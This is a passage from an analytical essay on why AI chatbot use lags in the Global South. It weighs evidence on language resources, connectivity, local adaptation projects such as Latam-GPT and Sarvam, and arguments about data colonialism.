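The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the three alternative methods gave intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group contains only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

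This is evidence about language rather than values because the classification doesn't depend on what people believe. The low-resource group includes Iceland, Pakistan, Botswana and the Philippines, which have little in common culturally. A shared value could explain the result only if it were common across this group and rarer in countries with similar incomes and infrastructure. That can't be ruled out, since the study did not control for culture scores, but a weakness in the technology is a simpler explanation.

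Education is a more likely confounder. The study did not control for schooling or literacy, and someone who can't read will get little from a text chatbot in any language. Countries where few people finish school may also produce less written text, which would make their languages low-resource. On the other hand, the controls may hide part of the effect of language. If people stay offline because there is little on the internet in their language, controlling for internet access removes some of that effect.

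The classification of countries is also rough. Nigeria counts as a high-resource country even though tens of millions of its people speak Hausa. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. French is the official language of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Benin, but Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource and the other two as high-resource. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, and Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

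### Switching to English

National averages can't show what people do when a chatbot handles their language badly. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, all with at least five conversations.

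In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. African languages were almost absent. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, 15 models averaged 64.6% in languages from Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in Asian and Pacific languages and 41.3% in African languages. The models therefore did worst in the languages of the regions where people most often used English instead.

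People who know English may therefore get around a poor language fit, while their neighbours who don't are left out. That would widen gaps within countries as well as between them. However, early users in poor countries are probably better educated than most people there, and so more likely to know English. They may also be used to writing English at school or work. Both would raise the share of chatbot use that is in English, even if chatbots were equally good in every language.

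Daepp and Slaughter also report that people used other languages less than a hundredth as often as English until models scored about 65% in them. The sampling accounts for some of this, because no country contributed more than 250 of the 54,841 users. If half of all users wrote mainly in English, a language spoken in only one country could reach at most about a hundredth of English's total. This limit can't explain why Arabic is rare, since people speak it in more than twenty countries.

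The study also found that schoolwork made up a larger share of chatbot use in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income) and leisure a larger share in richer ones (0.69). Early internet research had found the reverse within countries, with disadvantaged people spending more of their time online on entertainment.

If people in poor countries use AI mainly to learn, each user there might gain more than a user in a rich country who uses it for fun, which would help keep the divide from widening. But students may be the first to try chatbots in any country, and poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption. Professionals in rich countries may also have been paying for ChatGPT or Claude for work and using Copilot for leisure questions. And the schoolwork category includes both learning from a chatbot and getting it to do an assignment.

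### Whether language makes the gap grow

A language barrier can keep a country behind in AI use without widening the gap. Using the same controls, Misra and colleagues found that the change in AI use between 2024 and 2025 differed by only 0.08 points between the two groups of countries. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 2.0, and the remaining gap in 2024 was only 1.2 points, so the gap could have closed or doubled.

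The gap could also widen in percentage points even if AI's performance across languages stayed as unequal as it is now. Suppose poor language fit always lowers a country's AI use by 17%. Where 12% of people would otherwise use AI, the loss is about 2 points. If the spread of AI raises that 12% to 24%, the loss is about 4 points. So the recent widening of the North–South gap doesn't show that the language problem has got worse, particularly as the ratio of AI use between the two regions has hardly changed.

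AI is also getting better at low-resource languages. The World Bank notes that the latest general models, with modest extra resources, are increasingly reliable in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali, although Misra and colleagues write that high-quality training data is "the only solution" and that there is no technical workaround. If the World Bank is right, much of the gap could close without a separate model for each language. AI use has also risen quickly in Japan and South Korea, whose languages models now handle much better, but neither language is low-resource and other causes contributed.

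Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of each improved model as a natural experiment. Conversation records would be especially useful for this because they could distinguish new users from existing users who switched languages. If people who already used AI in English switch to Hausa, the tool has become more convenient for them, but the gap in use shrinks only if people who had not used AI before start using it.

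### Adapting AI to local conditions

The World Bank recommends that most developing countries adopt existing AI tools and adapt them to local languages, data and institutions. It advises them not to rely entirely on imported models, and to leave building the most advanced ones to the few countries that can afford it. It especially favours "small AI", which *Small AI, Big Impact* (World Bank, 2026) describes as practical, affordable software that runs on everyday devices and solves a specific local problem.

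The cheapest way to adapt a model is to give it local information without changing the model itself. Buenos Aires did this with Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot. When someone asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in a database and gives them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Boti had previously matched keywords, and the city wanted it to interpret questions about more than 1,300 official procedures by their meaning. The World Bank describes the purpose of the change but not its effect on how many people use the service.

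A service called Ask Viamo Anything lets people use an AI model through a basic phone. They dial a local number, ask a question aloud and hear a spoken answer, so they need neither an internet connection nor the ability to read. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, people typically asked about one or two topics in a single exchange when they first called. After using the service five to ten times, they had about five exchanges on three to five topics.

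The World Bank takes this as a sign of growing trust. But people who found the service useless would have stopped calling, so the remaining callers may have been the most enthusiastic from the start. Following the same callers from their first call would show whether their behaviour changed. The service is also adapted more to poverty and illiteracy than to culture, so its success would be weak evidence of whether people want an AI that shares their values.

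Governments have also backed whole models. Nearly 200 specialists from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, a project coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. They took Llama 3, which Meta had released for others to modify, and trained it further on a large amount of regional text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese.

Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of training text, so existing chatbots already write them well. Latam-GPT's main advantage would therefore have to be its knowledge of Latin America, which makes it a promising way to test cultural fit separately from language. Researchers could offer some people Latam-GPT and others the original Llama model, without telling them which they had, and compare how many kept using each. The World Bank's account describes how the developers built Latam-GPT but doesn't report how many people use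 it.

India went further and paid for models built from scratch. Its government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched two models trained entirely in India. Because foreign chatbots may soon work in the same languages, this large investment makes more sense if India also wants engineers and a supplier at home.

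*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report by Kapur and Rosenberg published by the American think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South and concludes that "contextual fit matters more than benchmark performance". By fit, Kapur and Rosenberg mean how well AI works with existing routines and social structures, which is much broader than language or national values. They also found that gaps in adoption tend to compound for people who are already excluded, particularly women. A chatbot could suit the men in a farming district but do little for the women, and a national average would not show the difference.

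### Electricity, connectivity and skills

Many people could not use a chatbot even if it understood their language, because they lack electricity or internet access. In low-income countries, according to the World Bank, less than half of the population has electricity and about a quarter has internet access. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide who lack mobile internet, about 3.1 billion live in places that have a signal and are offline because of cost and other obstacles.

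A simple multiplication shows why this limits what better language skills can achieve:

AI use = share of people online × share of those people who use AI

Suppose 25% of a country's people are online, 20% of them use AI, and better language skills raise AI use among them by a fifth, roughly the effect that Misra and colleagues estimated.

| | Online | Use AI, of those online | Use AI, of everyone |
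|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Better language fit | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| Twice as many people online | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 50% | 24% | 12% |

Doubling internet access adds 5 points, while improving language fit adds only 1. But the same language improvement adds 2 points once more people are online, so the two investments reinforce each other. The example may also understate the importance of language, because the people who come online last are often poorer and less educated, and fewer of them will know English or French.

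AI tools can also fail in places with an internet connection, for reasons that a better cultural fit wouldn't fix. Google tested a tool in Thai clinics that checked photographs of patients' eyes for a complication of diabetes. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from the conditions it had been trained on, and slow connections meant that uploads took more than a minute instead of a few seconds.

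A lack of skills also holds back firms. In its October 2026 review of regional economies, the World Bank reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and blames unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy. Some firms also have good reason not to adopt AI. Shops in rich countries can save money with cameras that replace cashiers, but where cashiers earn little, the cameras cost more than they save.

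Language still matters despite these constraints, since the Microsoft study found a gap even after controlling for electricity and internet access. But the constraints suggest that a government in one of the poorest countries that spends its whole AI budget on a national language model is probably addressing the wrong problem first, unless the model works over an ordinary phone call.

### When higher use creates dependence

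Critics of data colonialism dispute the assumption made so far that more use of AI is progress. They argue that AI companies take raw material from poorer countries and sell back the finished product, as colonial powers once did. Agarwal and colleagues describe the raw material as data from low-paid workers outside the West, which companies use to build models that work poorly for those workers' own regions.

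*Negative relationship between cultural individualism and ChatGPT usage* found that ChatGPT use was highest in countries such as Kenya, Pakistan and India. Żulicki interprets this use as economic exploitation as well as the spread of a technology. The clearest case is Kenya, where workers earned around 2 dollars an hour for helping to make ChatGPT safer, according to a 2023 *Time* investigation that he cites. Kenyans may therefore have supplied both cheap labour and some of the keenest customers, while most of the profit went abroad.

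On this view, a country could close the gap in use and still lose out on the benefits. Every conversation may help a foreign company improve its product, and local firms may never get the customers they need to compete. Once schools and offices have built their work around one company's chatbot, that company can raise its prices or withdraw the service. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that developing countries fear "a new cycle of digital colonialism" if they can't modify models or build their own. The World Bank also warns against deepening dependence on any single supplier.

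Heavy use is not by itself evidence of exploitation. A Kenyan student who gets free help with chemistry benefits, even if the company does too. Low pay for data workers is a separate wrong that would be just as serious if no one in Kenya used ChatGPT. Most European countries also depend on American models, so critics need to explain why dependence is colonial in Kenya but ordinary trade in Europe. Their best answer is that the European Union has more bargaining power, because it can regulate a foreign AI company or pay for an alternative much more easily than Kenya can.

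Local adaptation only partly reduces dependence. Boti relies on technology that the city developed with Amazon, Latam-GPT started from Meta's model, and Sarvam trained its models on Nvidia's chips. A government with a copy of an open model can keep running it whatever the developer does, but it may not get the next version. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

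Some of the argument's predictions are testable. If dependence is costly, companies should charge more, or offer worse terms, in countries where customers have no good local or open alternative. If local firms lose out, countries that adopted foreign chatbots early should produce fewer new AI companies than similar countries that adopted them late. The survey Żulicki used measured only how many people used ChatGPT, so it can't show who profited from it.
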